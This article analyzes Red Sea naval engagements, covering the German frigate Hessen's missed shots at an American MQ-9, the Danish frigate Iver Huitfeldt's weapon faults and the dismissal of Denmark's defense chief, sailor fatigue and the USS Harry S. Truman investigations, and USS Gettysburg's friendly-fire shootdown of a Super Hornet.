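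The drone's course was also weak evidence of an attack. marineforum reports that it was flying at less than 500 km/h and passing the ship rather than heading straight for it. At 300 km/h, a drone takes ten minutes to cover 50 km, so the crew could perhaps have waited to see whether it turned towards them or a merchant ship. Waiting was also risky, because a Houthi drone could have been heading for another ship, and the published accounts do not identify the ships nearby.

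German officials defended the decision. Defense minister Boris Pistorius said the crew opened fire after their attempts to identify the drone "were unsuccessful", according to DW, the German public broadcaster. Stempfle said it "only became clear in hindsight" that the drone was not hostile. DW's *Red Sea crisis* (2024) reports that Vice Admiral Jan Christian Kaack, the head of the navy, called the engagement "textbook".

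Kaack may well be right that the crew followed the procedure. If so, the procedure let them fire on an aircraft because all their attempts to identify it had failed. The invented doctrine statement in the previous section has the same weakness. In this case people carried out each step and had minutes to do it, but none of their checks could show that an American was flying the drone.

### Why the missiles missed

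According to the parliamentary briefing, the cause was a technical error in one of Hessen's radar systems, which the crew quickly found and corrected. A radar fault can easily make a working SM-2 miss, because the version that ships like Hessen carry depends on the ship's radar until the end of its flight. The missile homes in on radar energy that the ship reflects off the target.

marineforum adds that a passing target is harder to hit than an approaching one. If a drone is flying straight at the ship, it stays on roughly the same bearing while the missile flies out. Suppose instead that it is passing at 300 km/h, 50 km away. A missile averaging 900 meters a second needs about 56 seconds to get there, and in that time the drone moves 4.6 km sideways. The ship's computers have to predict that movement and correct for it. According to the magazine, Hessen's crew and specialists found an error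 in this calculation, the fire-control solution, and adjusted it.

The correction may not have worked immediately for every missile. Soon afterwards the crew detected a Houthi drone and, according to marineforum, probably fired an Evolved Sea Sparrow at it and missed again. They then shot it down with the ship's 76 mm gun. A second drone arrived 15 or 20 minutes later, and they destroyed it with a short-range RAM missile. In *German frigate successfully intercepts Houthi attack UAVs in Red Sea*, Tringham and Pape date both interceptions to 27 February, a day later than marineforum.

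Hessen's crew therefore ended up using their shortest-ranged weapons, as USS Gravely's crew had a month earlier. The drones were slow enough to allow a second attempt after a miss.

By the time the ship finished its mission on 20 April, its crew had escorted 27 merchant ships and fought off Houthi drones and missiles four times, according to Hessischer Landtag (2024), the parliament of the German state after which the frigate is named. The crew missed the MQ-9 only because of a radar fault. Otherwise, Germany would probably have destroyed an uncrewed American aircraft in its first days in the Red Sea.

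### Four drones and a dead launcher

Two weeks after Hessen's mistake, a fault on Iver Huitfeldt stopped the crew from firing at a drone they had good reason to shoot. The most detailed source is the Danish Defense Command's 13-page unclassified account, *Redegørelse (uklassificeret udgave)* (Forsvarskommandoen, 2024).

The mandate of the frigate Iver Huitfeldt covered self-defense and "extended self-defense", meaning the defense of ships nearby, but not joining American strikes on Yemen. In a fight, the captain, Commander Sune Lund, sat in a raised chair in the operations room and decided what the ship would do next. Fregatten Iver Huitfeldt (2024), a series of newsletters that Lund and the ship's chaplain wrote to the crew's families, describes the room. At the busiest moments, 44 of the 157 people on board worked there. They had screens and headsets, but they also shouted, and blew football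 whistles when a threat was coming in.

The Danish figure of 44 is for a full battle crew, so it is not directly comparable with the 10 to 20 people on watch in a US combat information center. More than a quarter of the people aboard the Danish ship were in one room when it fought, and some had to come from their bunks if an attack came at night.

The attack of 9 March 2024 began a little after 4 a.m., as part of a raid by about 15 drones on ships in the southern Red Sea. Lund said that his crew saw a drone heading for Iver Huitfeldt and the ships around it, and that "after making sure it was an enemy, we engaged and defeated it". Dee quotes him in *Danish frigate Iver Huitfeldt returns from Red Sea deployment* as saying that this happened three more times over the next hour, but Lund did not explain how the crew made sure the drones were hostile.

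The frigate carries its Evolved Sea Sparrow missiles in two launchers. After the crew fired the first missile, an error appeared in one launcher, and after they fired two more, it affected the other as well. When a fourth drone appeared, they tried to fire a missile at it and could not. They estimated that they were without these missiles for about 30 minutes. A low-flying drone could have flown from the horizon to the ship in a little over a quarter of that time.

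They fell back on the guns, which also had problems. The 35 mm gun jammed in the second half of the fight, and the crew could not use it again until they had shot down the fourth drone. Many of the 76 mm shells seemed to burst close to the ship or have no effect. The crew shot down all four drones, although for at least part of the fight they apparently had only the 76 mm gun and doubted its shells.

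Maritimedanmark.dk's *Iver Huitfeldt affyrede både missiler og kanoner* gives an early version of the sequence, based on a press meeting with the crew. The crew hit the first three drones with missiles, using a smaller Swedish-made fire-control system. For the fourth, they switched to the ship's main fire-control radar and found that it did not work, so they switched back and used the main gun. The three missile kills match the three missiles in the official account.

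That sequence would also explain why the crew blamed the radar, since their missiles stopped working at about the moment they switched from one radar to the other. They had seen something similar during training in Britain in late 2023, when data failed at least twice to pass properly between the command system and one of the radars. The crew concluded that the simulation had caused the problem and that it could not happen in real combat, but they changed how they operated the equipment to be safe. The Danish procurement agency also knew of a software weakness that could lock the system if operators did certain things.

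The agency's later analysis pointed instead to a previously unrecorded fault in the launcher. The crew had also accidentally triggered an error in the command system, but only after the missiles had stopped working. There was no sign of a radar fault.

Because of the wrong diagnosis, the agency told the ship on 13 March to use the suspect radar only for air warning and to guide missiles with the other system. Until the agency lifted the restriction on 21 March, the crew worked around a radar that was probably fine, and the launcher, which had probably failed, stayed on board. By then the ship had at least moved to a quieter area.

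A ship has two launchers partly so that it can keep firing if one fails. Suppose each has a 1 percent chance of failing in a fight. The chance of losing both is 0.01 percent if the failures are independent, but about 2 percent if a fault in either one always spreads to the other, which is worse than having only one launcher. The real odds are unknown, but on 9 March the crew got at most two more missiles from the second launcher before the fault reached it.

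The investigators left open whether the shells were defective. Lund reported that about half of the shells fired had burst early. The agency could not confirm that rate from the recordings, and it did not see a similar rate when another frigate, Niels Juel, fired shells from the same batches, made in 1989 and 1992. People fighting at four in the morning may well overestimate the number of early bursts, but a test firing does not reproduce every condition on the ship.

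### How much danger was the ship in?

Lund gave different impressions to different audiences. Right after the fight, he reported confidence in the ship's systems. Two days later, he told the chief of defense that the faults could have decided the battle if more threats had come. On his return, he told reporters that "at no time during the engagement were we left defenseless", according to Reuters' *Danish Frigate Suffered Weapon System Failure in Red Sea Combat* (2024).

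The crew could defend themselves against the four drones, which came one after another. The Danish Defence Command judged the risk from drones to be limited because the crew still had their main weapon against drones. It judged that the risk would have been greater, or high, if one or more missiles had arrived at the same time.

For half an hour, the ship lost the weapon best suited to a cruise missile, which made it easier to overwhelm even though the Houthis had not changed what they sent. The crew had decided to fire on the fourth drone, but the launcher did not respond. Automatic fire would have met the same fault, so the need for a person's approval did not cause the delay.

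### What followed in Copenhagen

The Danish government dismissed its highest-ranking officer, chief of defense General Flemming Lentfer, over how the armed forces had reported the faults. Lentfer heard about the problems from Lund on 11 March. On 13 March he briefed party leaders and two parliamentary committees about the four drones but did not mention any faults. That evening Lund sent a formal defect report.

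On 14 March Lund told Lentfer that, for safety, he needed to move the ship to a lower-threat area. It joined the ships protecting the carrier USS Dwight D. Eisenhower. The defense ministry learned of the faults a day later, from one line in a daily message about the ship trying to fix "challenges with weapon systems". When an official called to ask what this meant, the Defense Command described a radar problem and did not convey any urgency. It briefed the ministry again on 18 March, and the ministry's staff remembered being told that things had gone well.

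The Danish news site Olfi then published details of Lund's defect report. The ministry asked the Defense Command for an account on 2 April. The Defense Command wrote one in a few hours and sent it the same evening. In it, the command said officials had learned about the shells and the fire-control problem at the meeting on 18 March. The ministry disputed this, and the Defense Command, unable to confirm the claim, withdrew it the next day.

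Defense Minister Troels Lund Poulsen dismissed Lentfer on 3 April. "With the challenges we are facing, a new chief of defense is needed," he said, according to Defense News' *Denmark fires chief of defense, runs into more naval issues* (2024). Reuters reports that he called it a breach of trust. Major General Michael Hyldgaard took over temporarily. Iver Huitfeldt reached Denmark on 4 April, earlier than planned.

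Forsvarsministeriet's *Talepapir til FOU samrådsspørgsmål B vedr. hændelsen på Iver Huitfeldt* (2024), the text of Poulsen's statement to parliament on 2 May, stresses that the captain had judged the ship fully ready before it left. Lund had rated the ship and crew at 95 percent, so this is accurate, but it omits his warning at the end of January that the personnel situation "remains fragile". He wrote that inexperienced new sailors put an extra burden on the others, which could lead to exhaustion. He called the remaining equipment problems manageable.

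In December 2024, Poulsen wrote to parliament in *Status på afdækning af fejl på luftforsvarsmissilsystemet på Iver Huitfeldt* that the agency was still looking for the cause of the missile fault and expected to finish in early 2025. No final report appears to be public.

### Automatic modes in the European systems

Europe's warships use several combat systems, and much less is public about their firing modes than about the general design of Aegis. HMS Diamond, Caio Duilio and Alsace all fire Aster missiles. An Aster uses a radar in its nose to find the target at the end of its flight, so it depends less on the ship's radar than Hessen's SM-2s did. This automation begins only after a person or the combat system has launched the missile, so it does not determine who may permit the launch.

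The French Navy added air defense functions to SETIS, Alsace's combat management system. It also added three consoles to the operations room, for a total of 20, according to Naval News. The extra consoles let more people divide up the tracks, which suggests that the navy expected its crews to do much of the work by hand. SETIS may still have a mode that launches an Aster once a track meets set conditions, and so may the British and Italian systems, but the accounts of these engagements do not establish which settings the crews used.

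According to Bundeswehr (2024), a German Navy press release, Hessen's system combines data from the ship's own sensors and from allied ships, and spreads the work over more than a dozen computers so that it can survive damage. The accounts of the MQ-9 incident describe people trying to identify the drone and then deciding to fire, which fits manual or semiautomatic fire. The system cannot supply a drone's identity if allies have withheld it.

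In a newsletter, Lund praised the "high degree of automatism and muscle memory" with which his crew had fought, referring to the sailors' training rather than the weapons. People still made each decision, but much of what they did was drilled reflex, similar to the "pre-planned responses" that Carney's captain described.

### Were the European crews under less pressure?

They seem to have fought less often than the busiest American crews, though the navies count different things.

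| Ship | Time away or on the mission | Publicly reported fighting |
|---|---|---|
| Languedoc | seven months, partly in the Persian Gulf | at least one drone |
| Hessen | 57 days on the mission | four Houthi attacks, and the shot at the MQ-9 |
| Iver Huitfeldt | 66 days from leaving Denmark to returning | four drones in one fight |
| Alsace | 71 days | at least three ballistic missiles |
| USS Carney | six months of fighting | 51 engagements |
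| USS Mason | 215 days within reach of Houthi weapons | no comparable total |

Hessen's crew fought off an attack about once every two weeks, while Carney's crew had about two engagements a week. At Carney's rate, Hessen would have had 16 in its 57 days, but it had four. If attacks come at random, the true average behind those four could plausibly be anywhere from one to ten over that period, and 16 would be surprising. The difference is therefore probably real if both navies were counting attacks, but much of it could disappear if Carney's 51 engagements were counted by individual weapon.

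Carney is also unusual among American ships, because it was there from the first day and became well known for how much it fought. A better comparison would cover every US destroyer and every European ship, including HMS Diamond and the Italian and Greek vessels, and count attacks, weapons and days in range the same way for all of them.

The sample is far too small to compare how often crews fired at the wrong target. If Hessen's crew decided to fire five times, once at a friendly drone, its error rate was 20 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 72 percent. That one mistake doesn't show that German crews were worse at identification than American ones, or that Aspides was more dangerous for friendly aircraft than Prosperity Guardian. The weapons are no easier to rank. Alsace's crew stopped three ballistic missiles with Asters and Hessen's crew missed a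 slow drone with SM-2s, but a radar fault explains the misses at least as well as the choice of missile.

Shorter deployments probably helped crews by giving them less time to tire, but they also meant that a larger share of each mission fell in the first days, when everything was new. The first week was 12 percent of Hessen's mission and 3 percent of Mason's time within range. Hessen's crew fired at the MQ-9 in that first week, though a veteran crew might have made the same mistake if nobody would tell them whose drone it was.

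Germany also had few replacement ships. It has three air-defense frigates of Hessen's class, and when Hessen left in April, the navy planned to send the next one, Hamburg, in August. Longer tours would have narrowed that gap but kept the same sailors on watch longer. On the Danish frigate Iver Huitfeldt, many sailors, including some in the operations room, were already working six hours on and six hours off.

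## What did months of attacks do to the crews?

American crews were away much longer than most European ones. The U.S. Navy's *USS Carney Returns Home from Historic Deployment* (2024) reports that USS Carney's crew returned to Florida after 235 days. The carrier USS Dwight D. Eisenhower spent 275 days at sea, according to its captain's interview in Navy Times' *We had mission and purpose* (2024). Its crew had expected to be away about seven months, mostly in Europe, but the Navy extended the deployment in March 2024 and again in May, according to Janes.

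The time they spent under threat is harder to establish. Captain Chris Hill, who commanded Eisenhower, said the carrier returned to the Red Sea on 31 December and stayed about six and a half months. That would put its departure in mid-July, but Stars and Stripes (2024) reported that the strike group was crossing the Atlantic by 10 July. Hill was probably rounding, or including earlier weeks in the region. The newspaper gives a figure of about seven months for the Red Sea, the Bab el-Mandeb and the Gulf of Aden combined.

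The destroyers were more exposed than the carrier, which seemed to keep its distance from Yemen. Destroyers like USS Laboon spent six days out of seven within range of Houthi weapons, according to the Associated Press article *The US Navy is in its longest sea battle*, based on a June 2024 visit. Captain David Wroe, who oversaw the destroyers, said the threat came on "every single watch" and that some ships had been there for more than seven months.

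| Ship | Time away from home | Time under threat |
|---|---|---|
| Carney | 235 days | about six months of fighting |
| Mason | not given | 215 days within range |
| Laboon | not given | six days in seven within range |
| Eisenhower | 275 days, about seven months planned | about seven months, largely at a distance |
| Harry S. Truman | about eight months, six planned | from December 2024, with breaks |

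Crews also had few of the port visits that normally break up a deployment. Eisenhower's sailors had made one brief visit, to Greece, in almost eight months, according to CBS News. They posted dark memes around the ship about the lack of port visits, according to ABC News' *A US aircraft carrier and its crew have fought Houthi attacks*. Crews also use port visits to make repairs they can't make at sea, so fewer visits meant fewer chances to fix equipment.

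### Quiet watches and sudden alarms

Even on the busiest ship, most watches probably passed without a shot. A Carney sailor who stood two four-hour watches a day for six months would have stood about 360 watches. If the ship's 51 engagements had been spread evenly, about 17 would have fallen during those watches, or roughly one every 21 watches. The engagements actually came unevenly, with long gaps and a few very busy nights.

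Even quiet watches were stressful, because a missile could come during any of them. Commander Eric Blomberg of the Laboon said, "We only have to get it wrong once." Lieutenant Joseph Hirl, a naval flight officer on the Eisenhower, described the "day-in, day-out stress of knowing that we are being shot at" in the Associated Press article *US aircraft carrier counters false Houthi claims with 'Taco Tuesdays'*.

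A sailor named Martinez told Armangue and Copp (2024) that when an alarm sounded, it was "like a rush of adrenaline". Alarms also interrupt the sleep of people who are off watch, and they lose as much sleep to a false alarm as to a real one. There seems to be no public count of how often the Red Sea crews went to battle stations, or how many of those alarms were false.

Hill described some of the disruption on Eisenhower, which normally flew its aircraft for 10 to 14 hours a day. As the only carrier in the area, it also had to keep crews ready to launch outside those hours, sometimes very early in the morning. The crews launched these alert aircraft more often than he had expected.

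Destroyer crews also had to maintain their own equipment in the heat. Blomberg said Laboon's crew had never asked for technicians to come aboard, Fabey reports in *Self-sufficiency leads to success for Red Sea naval surface ship operations*. One of the ship's gunner's mates said the heat and humidity made the work tiring.

### How much sailors slept

Many US sailors were short of sleep before the Houthi attacks began. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed naval officers about their most recent deployment. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2021) estimates that 14 percent had slept the recommended seven hours or more a day, while 67 percent had slept five hours or less.

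GAO's *Lack of Sleep Has Left Our Military Less Combat Ready* (2024) reports that people serving on Navy ships average 5.25 hours of sleep a day. Navy watch teams are supposed to be able to get 7.5 hours, so over a week the average sailor would fall almost 16 hours short, or about two full nights of sleep. The article also cites Navy data showing that long periods without sleep impaired sailors about as much as being drunk.

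Even those averages may be too high. Investigators who later looked at sleep aboard Truman concluded that sailors who claimed five to seven hours were probably exaggerating. *A Survey Exploring How Watch Officers Manage Effects of Sleep Restrictions* notes a similar problem on merchant ships, where seafarers tend to falsify reports of the hours they work.

When sailors sleep also matters, because the body clock makes it easier to sleep at some hours than at others. Six hours off watch in the middle of the day may be worth less to a tired sailor than six hours off at night. *The Sleep Regularity Index* points out that most research on naval watch schedules has focused on how long people sleep.

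The Naval Postgraduate School, a Navy university in California, describes two schedules that show the difference. On the first, sailors stand watch for five hours and then have 15 off, which makes a 20-hour day. Someone who starts watch at 8 a.m. on Monday starts at 4 a.m. on Tuesday and then at midnight that night. Their sleep has to move four hours earlier each day, as if they were flying east across four time zones.

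The destroyer USS Stockdale adopted the second schedule some years before the Houthis attacked it. Sailors had three hours on watch, three off, three on and 15 off. They stood watch for a quarter of the time on both schedules, but the second repeats every 24 hours, so they could sleep at the same time every day. Whether Stockdale still used it in the Red Sea is not public.

Two of the school's researchers, Yokeley and Shattuck, compared the five-and-15 schedule with an alternative over four weeks aboard the destroyer USS Jason Dunham. Sailors took reaction-time tests on laptops around the ship and wore wrist devices that recorded their sleep. The study took place well before the Houthi campaign, and the crew was not under fire.

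Reaction time is useful for detecting fatigue, but the greater danger in a fight is that a tired watchstander overlooks a missile or misjudges what it is. Reacting half a second late would matter little, because the sea-skimming missile in the earlier calculations flies only 140 meters in that time. If a watchstander fails to notice it for 30 seconds, it covers 8.4 km, about a third of the distance from the horizon.

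### Missing a rare target

People tend to get worse at spotting rare signals during a long watch, which psychologists call a vigilance decrement. Their attention drifts when nothing happens, especially if they are sleepy. People can also learn from experience to expect nothing, which is why the former destroyer captain worried about watchstanders who discard clutter all day.

A simple model from signal detection theory shows how this leads to misses. Suppose a watchstander scores every radar return for how much it resembles a missile. In this example, which uses invented numbers, clutter scores 0 on average and missiles score 3, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

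A watchstander who reports every contact that scores above 1.5 reports 7 percent of the clutter and misses 7 percent of the missiles. Suppose that after weeks of false reports, the watchstander starts to report only contacts that score above 2.5. He or she then reports less than 1 percent of the clutter but misses 31 percent of the missiles.

Fatigue can have the same effect without any change in the threshold. If a tired watchstander picks up fewer details, so that missiles score only 2 on average, he or she also misses 31 percent of them at a threshold of 1.5, but false reports stay at 7 percent. A drop in false reports might therefore mean that the watch team had become more skilled or that it had stopped expecting missiles.

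Crews can also be overloaded during a raid, when watchstanders are fully awake and know that weapons are coming but have more contacts than they can check. One person would need nearly four minutes to check fifteen aircraft once, and sleep won't shorten that. Adding people or approving a rule in advance would help more.

Shorter watches and better sleep help on a quiet night. So does an automatic alert, which works as well in the fourth hour of a watch as in the first. A crew may need both kinds of help within minutes, because a raid can begin at the end of a dull watch, as one did at four in the morning for the Danish frigate Iver Huitfeldt.

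### What investigators found aboard USS Harry S. Truman

The best public evidence of strain on crews during the campaign comes from the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. In December 2025 the Navy released redacted investigations into the carrier's collision with a merchant ship and the loss of three of its jets. The captain and navigator were extremely short of sleep before the collision, according to Ynetnews' *Stress of fighting Houthis took toll on US Navy*.

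On 12 February 2025, five months into its deployment, Truman was approaching the Suez Canal behind schedule on its way back to the Red Sea. The sailors who stood deck watches told investigators they were sleeping two to four hours a day. They worked six hours on and six off, a schedule the Navy's report calls "ugly", according to Marine Corps Times' *Navy report on Truman crash cites fatigue, poor seamanship as factors* (2025).

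Under this schedule, sailors stood watch 84 hours a week, 50 percent more than the 56 in the Navy's staffing model. (The report says 150 percent, apparently confusing "150 percent of" with "150 percent more than".) Other duties brought their work week to 98 hours, which left 10 hours a day, split into two periods, for everything else. That was enough in theory for 7.5 hours of sleep, but some sailors had to choose between sleeping and eating, and often ate one meal a day.

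Task & Purpose's *USS Harry S Truman collision was nearly 'catastrophic,' investigation finds* reconstructs the last hour:

- At 10:55 p.m. the captain, Dave Snowden, went to his cabin, planning to sleep until 3 a.m. The carrier then sped up to 19 knots, although the plan was 10.
- Snowden later told the officer in charge of the bridge to notify him if any vessel came within 1,000 yards. The officer passed other ships without consulting him or the combat information center.
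- At 11:29 p.m. the carrier was still making 19 knots, when it should have slowed to 5.
- The bridge team misjudged which way the merchant ship Besiktas-M was turning. By the time Snowden reached the bridge, it was 500 yards away.
- The officer ordered a hard left turn, and 15 seconds later Snowden ordered a hard right. The ships collided at 11:45 p.m.

Even if the officer had followed Snowden's order, Snowden would have had little time to act. At 19 knots, Truman covered 1,000 yards in about a minute and a half and needed almost a mile and a half to stop. Nobody was hurt, but 120 sailors were asleep in a compartment about 100 feet from the point of impact. The Navy dismissed Snowden a week after the collision, though investigators found that his last-second action had probably prevented worse damage.

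Fatigue was a contributing factor, but the investigators named four root causes: poor seamanship by the officer on the bridge, the navigator's failures, weak teamwork and Snowden's abdication of responsibility. Several watchstanders had worried about the speed, but none told the officer, the navigator or the captain. Tired people may be less willing to challenge a superior. Inexperience could also explain the silence, since the investigators found that the watch teams had little training or experience.

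Hill, the former captain of Eisenhower, took command of Truman after the collision. He told investigators that the crew had been flying nearly every day since 15 March. On 28 April the carrier turned sharply to avoid a Houthi ballistic missile while sailors were moving a jet in the hangar. Nobody had warned them about the turn. The brakes failed and the jet rolled into the sea.

The Associated Press reports that the deck was unusually slippery, partly because constant flying had kept the crew from scrubbing it every ten days as scheduled. This is evidence of overwork, but the main causes were the brakes and the missing warning.

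Fatigue is more clearly linked to the loss of another jet on 6 May. An arresting cable, which stops a jet as it lands, failed because sailors had reassembled its machinery without a part that held a large pin in place. The pin worked its way out over at least 50 landings and then broke.

Investigators wrote that fatigue contributed to "the crew cutting corners on maintenance", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The sailor responsible for checking that maintenance probably never looked at it, the article says. The investigators also blamed poor oversight, a shortage of people and the pace of combat, and found that many of the sailors barely understood the equipment.

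According to one of the reports, the intensity of operations "led to a numbness among the crew" in parts of the ship, and some sailors had lost sight of why their work mattered. Ynetnews quotes the report but does not identify it.

These findings are about navigation, flight-deck work and maintenance, so they are only indirect evidence about decisions to fire. The maintenance failure is the closest parallel. Checking a machine that is nearly always assembled correctly is a lot like asking a friendly aircraft to identify itself for the twentieth time that day, because a tired person can skip either check many times before anything goes wrong.

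Investigators connected strain to one firing decision, when USS Gettysburg shot down a jet from Truman. They wrote that "physiological and psychological factors" may have affected the ship's watchstanders. But the shootdown happened on 22 December 2024, the day Truman first struck the Houthis, so months of Houthi attacks can't explain it.

### What captains did about fatigue

In late 2017, after two destroyer collisions killed 17 sailors, the Navy ordered surface ships to adopt schedules that let sailors sleep seven uninterrupted hours at the same time every night, according to Task & Purpose. GAO found that fatigue had contributed to both collisions.

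Only 40 percent of ships had put the seven-hour minimum into practice, and fewer than 20 percent limited the working day to 12 hours, according to Stars and Stripes' *Navy needs to do a better job managing fatigue among sleep-deprived sailors* (2021). The Navy later told Congress that most deployed ships were meeting its fatigue goals, but officials could not produce documents to confirm this, according to Naval Technology's *US Navy must continue to address sailor fatigue, GAO says*.

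A captain can't fix crew fatigue simply by rewriting the schedule, because watch hours depend on how many people are qualified for each station. With two, each must stand watch 12 hours a day; with three, eight hours; and with four, six. GAO found that the Navy routinely assigned fewer people to ships than its own workload studies called for. Training another watchstander takes time from people who are already tired, so a crew that starts a deployment with too few qualified watchstanders will find it hard to catch up.

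Hill tried to protect sleep on Eisenhower by planning it around people's body clocks. He said the air wing also had to adjust its schedule because of the extra alert launches. "We got better", he said in TWZ's *Carrier Captain In Combat*, though he gave no figures for sleep or mistakes before and after the change.

Delegating the decision to fire can also let a captain sleep, since the tactical action officer can respond to a missile without him. But this helps only if the people who stay awake are competent and rested. Snowden had gone to his cabin to sleep when the officer he left in charge drove the ship too fast and passed other ships without consulting him.

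Eisenhower also carried a psychologist, an extra clinical social worker, a civilian counselor and a dog trained to reduce stress. Wi-Fi, which Hill called a game-changer, let sailors talk to their families. Nobody appears to have published evidence that any of these measures improved performance on watch. After the strike group came home, the Navy screened more than 7,000 of the group's sailors for mental health, according to WAVY, a Virginia television station.

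Hill admitted morale was hard to measure, and joked that he did it by counting smiles. He met more than 2,700 sailors in small groups over almost a year and a half. When he told reporters the crew was doing great, a sailor would occasionally come up to him and disagree.

The Truman investigators recommended a stand-alone policy on crew endurance for the carriers and other commands of Naval Air Forces, with mandatory watch rotations that fit the body clock. They also suggested that captains and their deputies might wear sleep trackers, as professional athletes do. Trackers could help because a captain who has slept three hours may misjudge how tired he is, but the ship would still need someone to take over the watch.

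### Did practice make the crews better?

Crews may have improved as the months passed, even as they tired. Carney's captain, Commander Jeremy Robertson, said most of his crew's anxiety came after the first engagement, before they had learned the pattern of the attacks, according to Task & Purpose. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who took command of Eisenhower's strike group in June 2024, told Stars and Stripes that its members had become good at setting stress aside to concentrate.

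There are good reasons to believe them. A crew that has fought off twenty attacks knows what Houthi drones look like on radar, which friendly aircraft fly where, and which alarms to worry about. The two best-documented shots at friendly aircraft fit this explanation. The crew of the German frigate Hessen fired at an American drone in their first week, and Gettysburg's crew shot down the jet at the start of their group's fight with the Houthis. But two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and both also involved equipment or communication problems.

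The officers who described the improvement had reason to be proud of their crews and were speaking after successful deployments. Part of the improvement may also have come from analysts ashore correcting radar settings and other crews sharing what they had learned, so a crew could perform better in its sixth month without being any sharper.

Practice and fatigue can also affect different tasks. Crews get faster at launching missiles at clear threats after hundreds of repetitions. But to decide whether an unidentified aircraft is friendly, they have to notice what doesn't fit the usual pattern, which is harder when they are tired and the pattern has held for months. A veteran crew could therefore be faster than a new one against missiles but more likely to fail to recognize a friendly jet in an unusual place.

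Hill said that launching aircraft against threats became "at some point, routine". He meant this as praise and had worked to make it routine, because people can't live in a state of emergency for seven months. Investigators found that the crew of Truman had become numb. Both crews had grown used to being attacked, and a captain might not be able to tell whether a crew's calm came from routine or numbness.

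The Navy could partly answer this question from its recordings of engagements. Analysts could compare how quickly and accurately the same crew identified similar contacts in the first and sixth months. They would also need to know how much the watchstanders had slept, because a slower response in the sixth month could come from fatigue or from an experienced crew taking more care.

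## Why did USS Gettysburg fire on its own side's jets?

The crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two US Navy jets because it mistook them for Houthi cruise missiles. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the crew launched two SM-2 missiles in about a minute. The first destroyed an F/A-18F Super Hornet from the carrier USS Harry S. Truman, moments after its two aviators ejected. The second missed another Super Hornet. The crew also targeted a third but did not fire at it.

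Central Command's public statement that day, quoted in Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*, mentioned only one jet. The following month Admiral Jim Kilby, the Navy's second most senior officer, said Gettysburg had fired on "F/A-18s", in the plural, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy's vice chief speaks out on friendly fire* (2025).

On 4 December 2025 the Navy released a redacted 152-page report on its investigation, which Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh oversaw. Most of what the public knows about the night comes from reporters quoting the report.

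### The strike and the Houthi response

Truman's strike group reached the Red Sea about a week before the shootdown, and Gettysburg followed on 18 December, according to Marine Corps Times. (The article says Truman had been there ten days, but its dates give seven or eight.) The cruiser coordinated the group's air defense.

The confusion began in planning. The carrier's air wing prepared a briefing on defending the group during its first strike on Yemen, but the group's air and missile defense commander had not fully approved it, and some of the units involved never received it. Gettysburg's crew took no part in planning the strike. Members of the cruiser's watch team did not understand the strike's timing, how the aircraft would leave and return, or how the Houthis might respond, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment*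 (2025).

Not knowing the return plan seriously handicapped the crew. Aircraft normally return to a carrier along agreed routes, at agreed heights and times, so a crew that knows the plan can recognize a jet partly by where it is. Without the plan, the crew depends much more on the identity the combat system displays.

At about 5 p.m., the air wing launched the strike. The Link 16 data link went down an hour later and stayed down until just after 9 p.m. The Houthis fired drones and anti-ship cruise missiles at the carrier group sooner than Gettysburg's crew expected. Commanders then reassigned some of the strike jets to hunt for incoming drones and missiles.

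Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded Gettysburg, told investigators that this change "surprised" him and that he had called his superiors to voice concern. The published accounts do not give his reasons, but jets chasing drones no longer follow the strike's timetable and may fly low and fast through the same airspace as incoming missiles.

The attack seems to have been fairly small. A US official said at the time that the group had shot down two cruise missiles and two drones, and there were reports of other drones in the air, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. A year earlier, the destroyer USS Laboon and carrier fighters had shot down 17 weapons in ten hours. So the number of Houthi weapons alone probably did not overwhelm Gettysburg's crew, though they also had to identify every friendly aircraft in the air.

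Accounts differ on when the crew fired. Marine Corps Times puts both shots between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Zulu time (UTC) on 21 December. That was 2:25 a.m. on 22 December in Yemen, which is three hours ahead, and it fits Central Command's statement that the shootdown happened in the early morning. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) gives 11:25 p.m. as the local time, which is almost certainly a mistake. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* says "shortly before 2 a.m. local time", which is about half an hour too early.

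This timeline assumes that the earlier times are also in Zulu:

| Zulu time, 21 December | Yemen time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| about 5 p.m. | about 8 p.m. | The air wing launches the strike |
| about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. | about 9 p.m. to just after midnight | Link 16 is down |
| 11:25 to 11:26 p.m. | 2:25 to 2:26 a.m., 22 December | Gettysburg's crew fire two missiles |
| until almost 11:30 p.m. | until almost 2:30 a.m. | The officer running the strike group's watch gives no order to stop |

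Link 16 was therefore working again, at least in part, more than two hours before the crew fired, so the long outage can't by itself explain why they failed to recognize the jets.

### The last minutes before the shots

After the Houthi attack, the jets that had been defending the group received orders to return to Truman. At about the same time, a new watch team was taking over Gettysburg's combat information center.

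The cruiser's helicopter was also landing, and the crew reduced the coverage of the SPY-1, the main Aegis radar, until shortly before they fired. They probably did so because a powerful radar beam can interfere with a helicopter's electronics. An E-2D Hawkeye, a carrier aircraft whose radar can detect targets far beyond a ship's horizon, was overhead, but its radar was having problems too.

The gap in coverage may also have made the jets harder to identify. A watchstander who has followed a jet from a known position can keep its identity attached to its track. If the radar loses the jet and finds it again closer to the ship, the system may start a new track with no history. To watchstanders who have just sat down, that track could look like something that has just come over the horizon. No published account gives the positions where the jets' tracks began, so this is only a possible explanation.

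Some messages also went unacknowledged as the aircraft returned, and the carrier and the cruiser gave aircrews conflicting information. People on Gettysburg came to believe that all the friendly aircraft had landed, but at least three Super Hornets were still flying.

The first jet had been refueling other aircraft and was descending to land. Another Super Hornet, which had taken fuel from it shortly before, was about a minute behind. Task & Purpose describes both jets as returning from airstrikes in Yemen, but the Navy's Atlantic air command told TWZ that the lost jet had been on a refueling mission.

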